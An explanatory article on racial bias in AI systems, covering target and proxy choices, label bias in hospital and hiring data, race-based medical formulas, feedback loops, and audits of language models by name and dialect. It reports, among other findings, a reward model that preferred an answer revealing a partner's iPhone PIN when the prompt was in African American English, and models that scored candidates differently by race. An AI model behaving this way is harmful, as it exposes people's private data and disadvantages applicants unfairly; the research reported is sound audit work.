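# Racial Bias in AI Systems, and Why Fairness Metrics Do Not Match Civil Rights Standards

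## What is racial bias in an AI system, and how are such systems built?

Racial bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a difference between racial groups in how accurately the system works or in what people receive from it. People also use the term more loosely to mean illegal discrimination. The systems that raise this concern mostly sort people. They rank job applicants, price loans, match faces against photographs and select patients for extra care. A difference can arise even if nobody intends it and the system is not given anyone's race. Such software is now common in hiring. *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026) notes that algorithms screen job applications before any person has looked at a candidate's qualifications.

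### How a predictive system is built

Most of these systems make predictions. A computer finds patterns in a large set of past cases, and an organisation applies those patterns to new people. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), from the Department of Justice and other US federal agencies, describes automated systems in similar terms. For example, a company that runs call centres might get far more applications than its recruiters can read.

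The company first has to choose a problem. It might want to find people who will stay for years, find people who settle complaints quickly, or reduce the number of CVs it has to read, and each goal leads to a different system. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this stage "pre-design" and includes in it the decision about whether the problem calls for AI at all.

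Then the company gathers data, usually the files of people it hired in earlier years. From these it picks a target (or label), the recorded outcome that the model will predict. It might choose a good rating from a supervisor after twelve months. The company wants good work, but the rating records a supervisor's opinion of the work, which can differ from its actual quality. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a hypothetical engineer whose model, trained on human ratings of job candidates, seldom picks women. The engineer adds many more women to the data, but the model still seldom picks them because the new records contain the same kind of ratings.

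The developers also choose features, which are the facts about each applicant that go into the model, such as years of experience, a typing score, or the distance from home to the office. They usually leave out race, but some features can act as proxies, meaning they carry information about race anyway.

Training comes next. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, the model is a weighted sum:

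log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that an applicant would earn a good rating, the x's are the features, and the b's are weights. Training searches for the weights that make the predictions fit the past records as closely as possible. Larger models have many more weights and can capture more complex patterns, but they are trained with the same aim.

The system produces a score, but a recruiter needs a decision, such as interview or reject. The threshold is the score at which the decision changes. A threshold of 0.5 is common, according to *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness*, a teaching text, but the mathematics doesn't require it. UDRC's *True-positive rate and false-positive rate* gives the example of a model that predicts whether a child will like a present. The model gave a doll a score of 0.68, and the child did not like it. With a threshold of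 0.50, the model wrongly predicts that the child will like the doll, while raising the threshold to 0.75 makes the prediction a correct no without changing the score.

Before relying on the system, the developers test it on records they held back from training, because a model nearly always does better on the cases it was trained on than on new ones. When the company then puts the system to use, this year's applicants may differ from those in the old records, and recruiters may follow the scores blindly or overrule them on a hunch. The people they hire will supply the data for the next version, which can then repeat earlier mistakes.

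Developers instead train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, first to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. An employer who asks one to rank CVs may therefore get an answer from a model that nobody trained specifically on hiring records.

### Screener A and the basic rates

In a numerical example, a hypothetical system called Screener A scores 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants for the same job. A "good" applicant is one who would do the job well according to the employer's records.

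| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Good | 500 | 300 |
| Not good | 500 | 700 |
| Advanced | 500 | 300 |
| Advanced and good | 400 | 240 |
| Advanced and not good | 100 | 60 |
| Rejected although good | 100 | 60 |
| Rejected and not good | 400 | 640 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the recorded outcome the model predicts. It is 50% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, here an advance to the next round. The selection rates in this example are also 50% and 30%, but they need not match the base rates. An employer with only a hundred interview slots would have far lower selection rates with the same base rates.

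Two further rates compare the decisions with the records. The true positive rate is the share of good applicants whom the screener advances. It is 80% in each group, with 400 of 500 good white applicants and 240 of 300 good Black applicants advancing. The false positive rate is the share of applicants who are not good whom the screener advances. It is 20% for white applicants (100 of 500) and about 8.6% for Black applicants (60 of 700). If the employer raises the threshold, fewer people advance, so neither rate can rise. How far each rate falls depends on how the scores are spread within the group.

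Real employers rarely have all the data in this table. They learn how well people work by hiring them, so they would normally never find out that Screener A had wrongly rejected 100 white and 60 Black applicants. The table also depends on the employer's records. If supervisors rate Black employees lower than white employees for the same work, then 300 is too low, and every rate in the Black column that uses it is wrong.

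### Three meanings of "bias"

Statisticians use "bias" to mean error that consistently goes in one direction. Unlike random error, it does not even out over many cases, which is roughly how Schwartz and colleagues describe it. With racial bias, the concern is that a system's errors are larger, more frequent, or of a different kind for one racial group than for another.

In a second sense, bias is an unequal outcome, as when a smaller share of one group than another gets the interview or the loan. A system can be biased in this sense even if it makes no mistakes.

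The third sense is a legal wrong. The two main forms in US law are disparate treatment (treating a person differently because of race) and disparate impact (a neutral practice that harms a racial group disproportionately and lacks sufficient justification).

Any of the three can occur alone, but they often occur together, which is one reason people conflate them. Suppose a company builds a screening tool, tests it on old applications, finds that it overlooks good Black applicants twice as often as good white ones, and scraps it. The errors differed by race, but no applicant gained or lost anything, and nobody has a legal claim.

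Suppose an airline considers only people who already hold a commercial pilot's licence, and its software checks the licences without error. If 40% of white applicants and 25% of Black applicants hold one, the selection rates will be 15 points apart. The Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, as Banks and colleagues summarise it, barred employment practices that disproportionately excluded racial minorities "without sufficient justification". The airline has very probably broken no law, because a pilot needs a licence. One may still think it unjust that fewer Black applicants had the chance to train, but that happened long before the software ran.

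An employer can also discriminate illegally without changing the statistics. Suppose a screening tool is equally accurate for Black and white applicants and advances the same share of each. A recruiter then rejects one Black applicant because of race and advances another, equally qualified Black applicant to keep the totals even. The rates stay the same, but the rejected applicant has still suffered disparate treatment.

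Unlike the other two senses, the legal sense also depends on who acted and in what line of business. Software has no intentions, so someone who sues has to hold a person or an organisation responsible. US statutes also vary by sector. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a textbook chapter, lists Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for employment, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 for housing and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 for lending. It also describes how ride-hailing companies have been able to avoid liability under Title VII when they dismiss drivers based on passengers' ratings, which may well reflect prejudice. Even where a statute plainly applies, regulators and courts had no uniform way of measuring unlawful bias as of March 2022, according to Schwartz and colleagues.

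### How anyone knows an applicant's race

Calculating the rates for Screener A requires recording each applicant's race, which can be done in more than one way. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) argues that "race" in a dataset may mean the box a person ticks on a form, the race other people take them to be, the race they believe others see, or physical traits such as skin colour. These can disagree for the same person, and which one to use depends on the question. The ticked box suits a study of disease rates, but the race others perceive is often a better measure for studying discrimination, because a prejudiced recruiter reacts to an appearance, an accent or a surname and never sees the box.

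Analysts do not always know which kind they have. The best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness concerns COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. One of the journalists whose analysis began that dispute told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the Florida county the data came from had classified defendants by race.

US employers have long judged workers' race by appearance. Since 1966 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, has required larger private employers to report their workforce by sex and race. The EEOC's *2024 EEO-1 Component 1 Data Collection Instruction Booklet* lists seven categories for reporting race, including "Two or More Races". Employers usually filled in the form by looking at people, as the commission acknowledged in the Federal Register (2005) when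 it moved to favour self-reporting. Observation remained the fallback, and Fisher Phillips' *EEOC Preparing to Open EEO-1 Reporting on May 20*, a law firm's advice for the 2025 round, tells employers to let staff identify themselves first and to classify by sight anyone who does not.

The commission proposed in July 2026 to drop this reporting requirement, arguing that the data are unnecessary for enforcement and a burden to collect, according to *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026). By 8 December it had voted 2–1 to end the collection, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026). The form covered only employees, so its data alone could not give a selection rate for applicants.

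The race listed in hospital records does not always match the race people report for themselves. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* compared the records of three children's health systems with the answers of 4,333 parents. Even under the most lenient matching, the records had the wrong race for as many as one child in five in one system and one in nine in the other two. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison in which electronic records listed the correct race for only 70.9% of the people who called themselves Black.

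When people have not reported their race and no observer has recorded it, analysts infer it from names and addresses. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that LinkedIn, the professional networking site, estimates race to test its ranking systems. The company has self-reported race for only about 6% of its US members, and those members may not resemble the rest. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts from the share of people with a given surname who belong to each race and adjusts it by where the person lives. Suppose there are only two groups, 40% of people with some surname are Black and 60% are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so a resident with that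 surname has a two-thirds chance of being Black. LinkedIn uses such probabilities as weights in group averages and assigns no member to a race, while other analysts give each person the most likely label.

That second practice mislabels many people. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested about 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their own race, using a version of the method that also considers first names. Of the 433,825 voters who said they were Black, the method labelled 280,480 Black and 140,072 white.

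Mistakes on that scale would make Screener A's racial gap look smaller. Suppose 300 of its 1,000 Black applicants, picked at random, are recorded as white. The "white" group now has 1,300 people, and 590 of them, or about 45%, advanced. The "Black" group has 700 people, and 210 of them, still 30%, advanced. The measured gap has shrunk from 20 points to about 15, although the screener's decisions are the same.

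Real mistakes in inferring race are not random, though, and they can widen a measured gap as well as narrow it. Xin and colleagues matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for that person's ZIP code, age and gender. The gap between Black and white voters was 29% larger with inferred race than with self-reported race, while the gap between Asian and white voters was about 14% smaller. The Black-white gap was probably overstated because the method relies on location. It tends to label a Black voter in a mostly white ZIP code as white, so the people it does label Black live disproportionately in Black neighbourhoods, where premiums are higher. The opposite error appears in data on small business loan applications from 2017 to 2019. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a racial gap in approval rates of 2.3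 percentage points when analysts inferred race from images of the applicants, and 1.4 points when they inferred it from surnames and addresses.

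## How do data, labels and design choices bring racial bias into a system?

Racial bias can enter a predictive system when developers collect records, when they choose what to predict and which features to use, and when an organisation acts on the scores. The remedy depends on where the bias entered. Adding records from Black applicants may help a hiring model that was trained on too few of them, but not one that was trained on unfair ratings.

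### Too few examples of one group

When one group supplies 90% of the training records, errors on the other 10% add little to a model's total error, so the model mainly fits the larger group's patterns. This harms the smaller group when its patterns differ. For example, an inflamed rash usually looks red on light skin but can look purple or brown on dark skin, so a model trained mostly on images of light skin may miss it on dark skin. In a 2020 *Nature* comment, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus suspect that underrepresentation in training data is also why some software fails to detect Black faces.

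In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested how much underrepresentation matters by deleting some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data in seven public datasets. They then tested the resulting models on unaltered samples. One dataset contains photographs of skin conditions, 86% of them on light skin. When models were trained on all the training photographs, the true positive rate was 9 points lower for dark skin than for light skin. When all the photographs of dark skin were removed from the training data, the gap was 11 points, a change small enough to be due to chance. Most of the other datasets gave similar results. The largest increase was in an income dataset, where the gap between men and women grew from 8 points to 21 when all women were removed from the training data.

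A shortage of examples therefore explains less than people often assume, at least in these datasets. But the experiment could only remove photographs, and just 14% of the original photographs showed dark skin. A model trained on equal numbers might have done better than either version.

### Records of unequal treatment

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers job applications that were identical except for the name. Applications from "Lakisha" and "Jamal" got significantly fewer callbacks than those from "Emily" and "Greg". A screening model trained on those employers' callback records would reduce its error by giving lower scores to applications with any sign that the applicant is Black, because equally good CVs had different outcomes. Deleting the names would remove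 the clearest sign, but schools, clubs and addresses can also indicate race.

Isley and colleagues measured how much of such a prejudice a model passes on. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions staff had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as fair. Then they added a prejudice of known size, raising men's scores by an average of b points and lowering women's by the same amount. Software turned each application into about 1,000 numbers (an "embedding" of the text), and a model learned to predict the altered scores from those numbers without a gender column. Finally, the researchers had a language model rewrite the applications in male and female versions and compared the predictions. The gap between the two versions follows a simple formula:

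gap = gap without the added prejudice + 2b × d

Here d measures how strongly the text reveals gender. It is the difference between the male and female versions in the probability, given the embedding, that the applicant is a man. If the text gave no clue, d would be 0, but the researchers estimated it at 0.91. With b = 1, the added prejudice creates a 2-point gap between men and women, and the model reproduces 1.82 points of it.

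This experiment concerned sex, and the researchers supplied the prejudice themselves, so it doesn't measure how biased real reviewers are. But nothing in the formula is specific to sex. A model will pass on racial prejudice in the same way, to the extent that an application reveals race.

The first term in the formula was not zero either. Even when it learned from the original scores, the model favoured the female version of an application by 0.64 points, with a wide margin of error (±0.56). The gap almost vanished when the researchers added information about applicants' past performance that the embeddings had captured poorly. They think the model had been using gender to fill in for the missing information. They suggest that the same thing may have happened at Amazon, where an internal hiring tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's". If that tool lacked some fact relevant to the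 job, it could have penalised the word even if Amazon's past hiring decisions, which most people blame, had been fair. In that case, the solution would have been to give the tool more facts about each applicant.

Police records are unfair in a different way, because they depend on where officers look. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study of Seattle that compared drug arrests with surveys and street observation. Because police concentrated on certain areas, they arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did. A model that predicts arrests from such records will overstate the risk that Black people offend.

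Instruments can introduce errors too. A pulse oximeter, a finger clip that estimates blood oxygen, tends to read too high on dark skin. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) warns that these readings enter the electronic health records that developers use to build medical AI. A model built on them to detect dangerously low oxygen will miss some Black patients, and adding more readings from the same device would not fix this.

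### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that health systems use to find patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

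Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial system works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, and to data on the patients' later health. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the care programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

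At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients.

Yet the program predicted its target well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and white patients $34,059. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Autor, 2025), presents the bias as a puzzle, since race was not an input, patients with identical histories got identical scores, and the predictions were accurate for each race. The bias came from the target, which was cost. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of them had insurance, but poverty can still keep people from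 care, for instance when they lack transport or can't leave work. Distrust and doctors' prejudices may also contribute. In a trial the paper cites, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors took up more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors.

A model can predict cost perfectly and still rank patients wrongly by need. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $3,000 of spending for a white patient and $2,000 for a Black patient, who gets less treatment for it.

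| Patient | Chronic conditions | Cost next year | Rank by cost | Rank by illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patient 1 | 7 | $21,000 | 1 | 1 |
| White patient 2 | 5 | $15,000 | 2 | 3 |
| Black patient 1 | 6 | $12,000 | 3 | 2 |
| White patient 3 | 3 | $9,000 | 4 | 5 |
| Black patient 2 | 4 | $8,000 | 5 | 4 |
| Black patient 3 | 2 | $4,000 | 6 | 6 |

If the care programme has two places, a model that predicts every cost exactly gives both to white patients, and the second goes to someone with five conditions ahead of someone with six. Making the cost model more accurate can't fix this because its predictions are already exact. In the paper's words, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health", and this holds as long as equally sick patients receive unequal care.

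Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models, each to predict a different target, on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the remaining third. They used the same method and again left out race. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% of scores were Black. The share was 21.0% when the model predicted avoidable costs, which come from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but those figures come from a simulation rather than a trained model. In the simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off.

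The chronic-conditions model was worse at identifying expensive patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's top group. Developers of these tools had reasons to choose cost as the target, since insurers record it well, care programmes exist partly to save money, and a Society of Actuaries evaluation judged ten leading tools by how well they predicted it. The argument against cost is that care programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they raise some kinds of spending, such as primary care.

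Doctors could have corrected the scores but mostly did not. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with the same score would have made that share 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a prediction target that combined cost and health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the change into a later version.

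Zanger-Tishler and colleagues returned to the case using a version of the hospital data altered to protect patients' privacy. They kept cost as the target but removed past spending and demographic features, which reduced the number of features from 150 to 128. The smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. Past spending helps to predict future spending partly because it reflects who can get care, so removing it made the model's predictions depend more on illness.

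The replacement target, a count of chronic conditions, also has a weakness, because it includes only diagnosed conditions. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) raises this problem for Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, whose payment formulas rely heavily on diagnoses. If doctors diagnose fewer of a minority group's illnesses, the formulas predict too little spending for that group. The same gap would cause a model that predicts chronic conditions to underestimate how sick Black patients are, though probably by less than a model that predicts cost.

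### Why deleting race does not delete race

Banks and colleagues describe a lender whose model predicts default without being given anyone's race. Applicants who shop at certain retailers, hold accounts at certain banks or live in certain neighbourhoods default more often, so the model uses these facts in its predictions. Segregated housing, unequal inherited wealth and unequal access to mainstream banks have tied all three to race. The model uses information linked to race without being told to, because much of what predicts default in the United States also differs by race.

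The lender might respond by deleting the neighbourhood. Suppose it has equal numbers of Black and white applicants, and 80% of the Black applicants but only 20% of the white ones live on the east side of the city. Anyone guessing race from the neighbourhood alone would be right 80% of the time. Now suppose the bank is a weaker clue: 70% of Black applicants and 30% of white ones use a particular bank. A particular shop has the same split, and within each race the two facts are independent. Among applicants who use both the bank and the shop, the share who are Black is

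(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 84%

For these applicants, the two weak clues together predict race better than the neighbourhood did. With five clues of this strength, guessing the race that most of them indicate would be correct for about 84% of all applicants. A real lender may have hundreds of features, so deleting the most obvious proxy often changes little.

Deleting every feature that differs by race would also delete useful information, since income and existing debts differ by race and bear directly on whether someone can repay. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues offer a rule for deciding which features to drop when the recorded target is a flawed measure of the real outcome. Under their rule, a developer should drop a feature if, among people who are otherwise alike in the data, it predicts a higher recorded target but a lower real outcome, or the reverse.

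Including neighbourhood can bias predictions about crime. Suppose two people each have two past arrests, and police catch one in five offences in the first person's neighbourhood but one in ten in the second's. Two arrests then suggest about ten offences by the first person and about twenty by the second. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on how much people offend, the first person is more likely to be arrested again but less likely to commit another crime. A model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime should therefore ignore neighbourhood. But nobody can directly observe how neighbourhood relates to offending, and if living in the heavily policed area is associated with more of it, leaving neighbourhood out makes the predictions worse.

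A proxy can also do harm when it seems medically relevant. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) found that a language model rating the urgency of emergency patients treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of more severe illness. White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than equally ill Black patients, so the model could rate them as more urgent.

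### Formulas that include race openly

Some medical formulas explicitly include race. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, together with age and sex. From 2009, US laboratories widely used a formula that multiplied this estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its developers added the multiplier to make the estimates more accurate, because they had found that Black participants in their studies had more creatinine in their blood than white participants whose kidneys worked equally well.

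The race term could delay a Black patient's access to a kidney transplant. In the United States, a patient can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when the estimate falls to 20. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the formula without its race term gives 18 for both. The white patient qualifies, but the Black patient's estimate is multiplied by 1.159, which raises it to about 20.9, so that patient can't start accumulating waiting time until the disease gets worse.

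In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula without race. Its developers had refitted all the weights instead of just deleting the multiplier, which lowered the estimates for Black patients and raised them slightly for everyone else. From January 2023 the national transplant network required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed. The new formula tends to estimate kidney function a little too low for Black patients and a little too high for others. Measuring a second substance in the blood, cystatin C, reduces both errors, so a better measurement can partly replace the race term.

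Other specialties have also reconsidered the use of race. According to *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (2023), an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that doctors should not consider race when they interpret lung function tests, because lung disease in Black patients was going undiagnosed. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* (2026) reports that critics in the United Kingdom have questioned using ethnicity in kidney function estimates because it may affect specialist referrals and transplant eligibility.

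### Scores that feed other scores

A credit score predicts whether someone will repay a debt, but landlords, insurers and employers use it as well. Redlining, the past practice of refusing loans in Black neighbourhoods, still affects credit scores, so its effects can spread to these other decisions. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) calls this "cascading algorithmic bias". For example, a company that screens tenants may build the credit score into its own score. The landlord then sees a single number and may not know that credit history went into it.

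A score that works well for lenders may be a poor guide for landlords. For example, old credit card debts are weak evidence of whether a landlord will receive the rent when a government housing voucher covers it. Tenants made this argument against the screening company SafeRent, which settled in 2024.

When several institutions use the same score, they also tend to reject the same people. Suppose a landlord and an employer both require a minimum credit score that 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants meet. Everyone who fails one check fails the other, so 30% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants lose both the flat and the job. If they had used two unrelated tests with the same pass rates, only 9% and 25% would have lost both. An auditor who examined only one of the tests would find a 20-point gap either way and miss this difference. Chien and colleagues, who reviewed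 15 US legal actions over algorithmic discrimination, say that investigators still lack methods for measuring how bias builds up across linked decisions.

### When decisions produce the next training data

Someone who loses a job because of a low credit score may then miss payments, which lowers the score further. In this feedback loop, a system's decisions help create the records that its developers use to train or update it.

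In policing, for example, suppose two districts, north and south, each have 1,000 offences a year. Last year officers patrolled the north more heavily and made 60 arrests there and 40 in the south. A new system assigns 100 officers in proportion to past arrests, and each officer makes one arrest, so this year's totals are again 60 and 40, which seems to confirm the prediction. After ten years the records show 600 arrests against 400, and the false difference between the districts looks more certain. If the police instead send 80 officers to whichever district has more recorded arrests, the split becomes 80 to 20 within a year. If the north is mostly Black, the difference becomes a racial disparity in the arrest records, and later models will learn from it.

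The districts are invented, but real records also reflect enforcement. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that used mobile phone movements to measure how often drivers sped. Police still issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods after the researchers accounted for this.

The hospital program could also create a feedback loop. Care management raises spending on primary care and help at home, so patients who get into the program may cost more in those categories the following year. A model that predicts cost might then score them higher again, while still predicting low costs for equally sick patients who never got in.

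### What more data can repair

More records of the same kind help mainly when a group is missing or rare in the training data and its patterns differ from everyone else's. They do not correct a wrong target or an unfair rating. Ceccon and colleagues compared the effects of missing people and wrong labels. They deleted people from the training data, and they also changed the labels of people in the disadvantaged group from the good outcome to the bad one. They measured how well group membership could be predicted from the other features, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows gaps in the true positive rate, in percentage points, for the four datasets in which the groups are defined by race or skin colour.

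| Dataset | Original gap | Gap with the group removed from training | Gap with all its good outcomes mislabelled | Strength of proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 17 | 16 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Employment | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| Skin conditions | 9 | 11 | 28 | 0.89 |
| Violent crime by community | 33 | 28 | 67 | 0.98 |

False labels did the most harm where the features were strong proxies for race. A model can apply one group's false labels to that group alone only if the features distinguish the groups. In the employment data, the features are weak proxies for race, so the false labels also lowered the true positive rate for white people, and the gap between the groups grew little.

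The researchers also mislabelled only a fifth of the good outcomes and tested whether the group then fared better when it was included in the training data or left out. In six of eight comparisons, including those for sex, age and marital status, the gap was smaller when the group was left out. Most of these differences were smaller than their standard deviations, so they don't justify leaving anyone out, but they suggest that collecting more files from a disadvantaged group without checking the labels may not help.

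Correcting bad labels requires a different kind of data, but sometimes a small amount is enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) revisited the choice between predicting costs and predicting chronic conditions. A racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, only 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased target, though someone still had to think of that target and record it for those patients.

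When no better label exists, developers can restrict the model's inputs. Isley and colleagues replaced their embeddings with hundreds of items that experts considered relevant to admission, such as grades, coursework and work experience, and used a language model to score every application on each item. Models built on these items selected a stronger class with a smaller gap between men and women, even though they were trained on the same biased scores.

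Correcting a feedback loop requires records that the system would never produce by itself. An employer could hold extra interviews with a few randomly chosen applicants whom the screener rejected, hire the good ones and see how they perform.

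## Do large language models treat people differently by race?

Large language models can treat people differently by race. The size of the gap and the group it favours depend on the model, the task and how race is revealed. When only a name indicates race, models released since 2024 mostly show small gaps or none, and the clearest gaps in hiring favour Black candidates. Dialect tends to have a larger effect than names, and it disadvantages people who write in African American English.

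### How bias gets into a language model

A language model that ranks CVs can learn racial bias from several sources, including the web text used for pretraining, even if it was never trained on an employer's records. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, note that this web text includes "Mock Ebonics", writing that makes fun of how Black Americans speak. They argue that developers filter out much openly racist text but do nothing comparable about subtler prejudice, so models still learn it.

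Filters can also remove harmless text. African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. *Data Caricatures* (Deas et al., 2025) found that open collections of training text often underrepresent and misrepresent it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) reports that it makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major collections, and automated quality and toxicity filters discard it disproportionately.

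After pretraining, developers usually train a model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 examples, once in standard English and once in a machine translation into African American English. On average, the reward models picked the answer people preferred 4 percentage points less often in the dialect version. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model correctly scored a refusal highest in standard English but preferred an answer that gave a PIN in the dialect version.

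All 17 reward models also scored the translated answers lower than the standard English ones, but clumsy translation may explain part of the gap. Across 2,365 pairs where people wrote both versions, six models scored standard English higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no clear difference.

The wording of a prompt can also add bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, on job advertisements with varied wording. Inclusive wording favoured non-white candidates, while coded exclusionary wording, such as an emphasis on cultural fit, penalised them. The models also played job seekers and rated their interest in a job from 1 to 10. Black personas gave the coded advertisements the lowest scores, about 6.8 for both men and women.

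### Swapping the names on a CV

The most common audit copies field experiments in which researchers sent employers identical applications from "Emily" and "Lakisha". Auditors show a model the same CV under different names, so any consistent difference in its answers must come from the name.

In an early audit of this kind, published in 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models as tools for ranking CVs by how closely they match a job description. They reported that the models favoured white-associated names in 85% of cases and female-associated names in 11%.

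*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 chat models in June 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates, one white and one Black, for real entry-level jobs. It saw one candidate at a time and answered only "yes" or "no" to whether that candidate should get a phone interview. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, only the white candidate got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The selection rate was thus 2.12 percentage points higher for white candidates, or (953 − 443) / 24,024. In a field experiment at 108 large US companies, human recruiters favoured white names by 1.6 points.

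Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results could be chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The table gives five of the 14 results, where positive numbers mean the model favoured white names.

| Model | Released | Gap in selection rates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
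| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

Gaps of this size matter when a model screens many people. If 50,000 Black people applied to an employer whose model had GPT-3.5-turbo's gap, about 1,060 fewer of them would get an interview than if they had white-associated names.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models in September 2026: the open-weight Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The gap in shortlisting rates for jobs was 0.2 points, small enough to be chance. Being listed first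 helped a candidate about as much as any effect of race they measured. To check that the test could detect bias, they planted artificial gaps in the medical rankings. The test reliably found the large gaps but not ones as small as earlier audits had reported.

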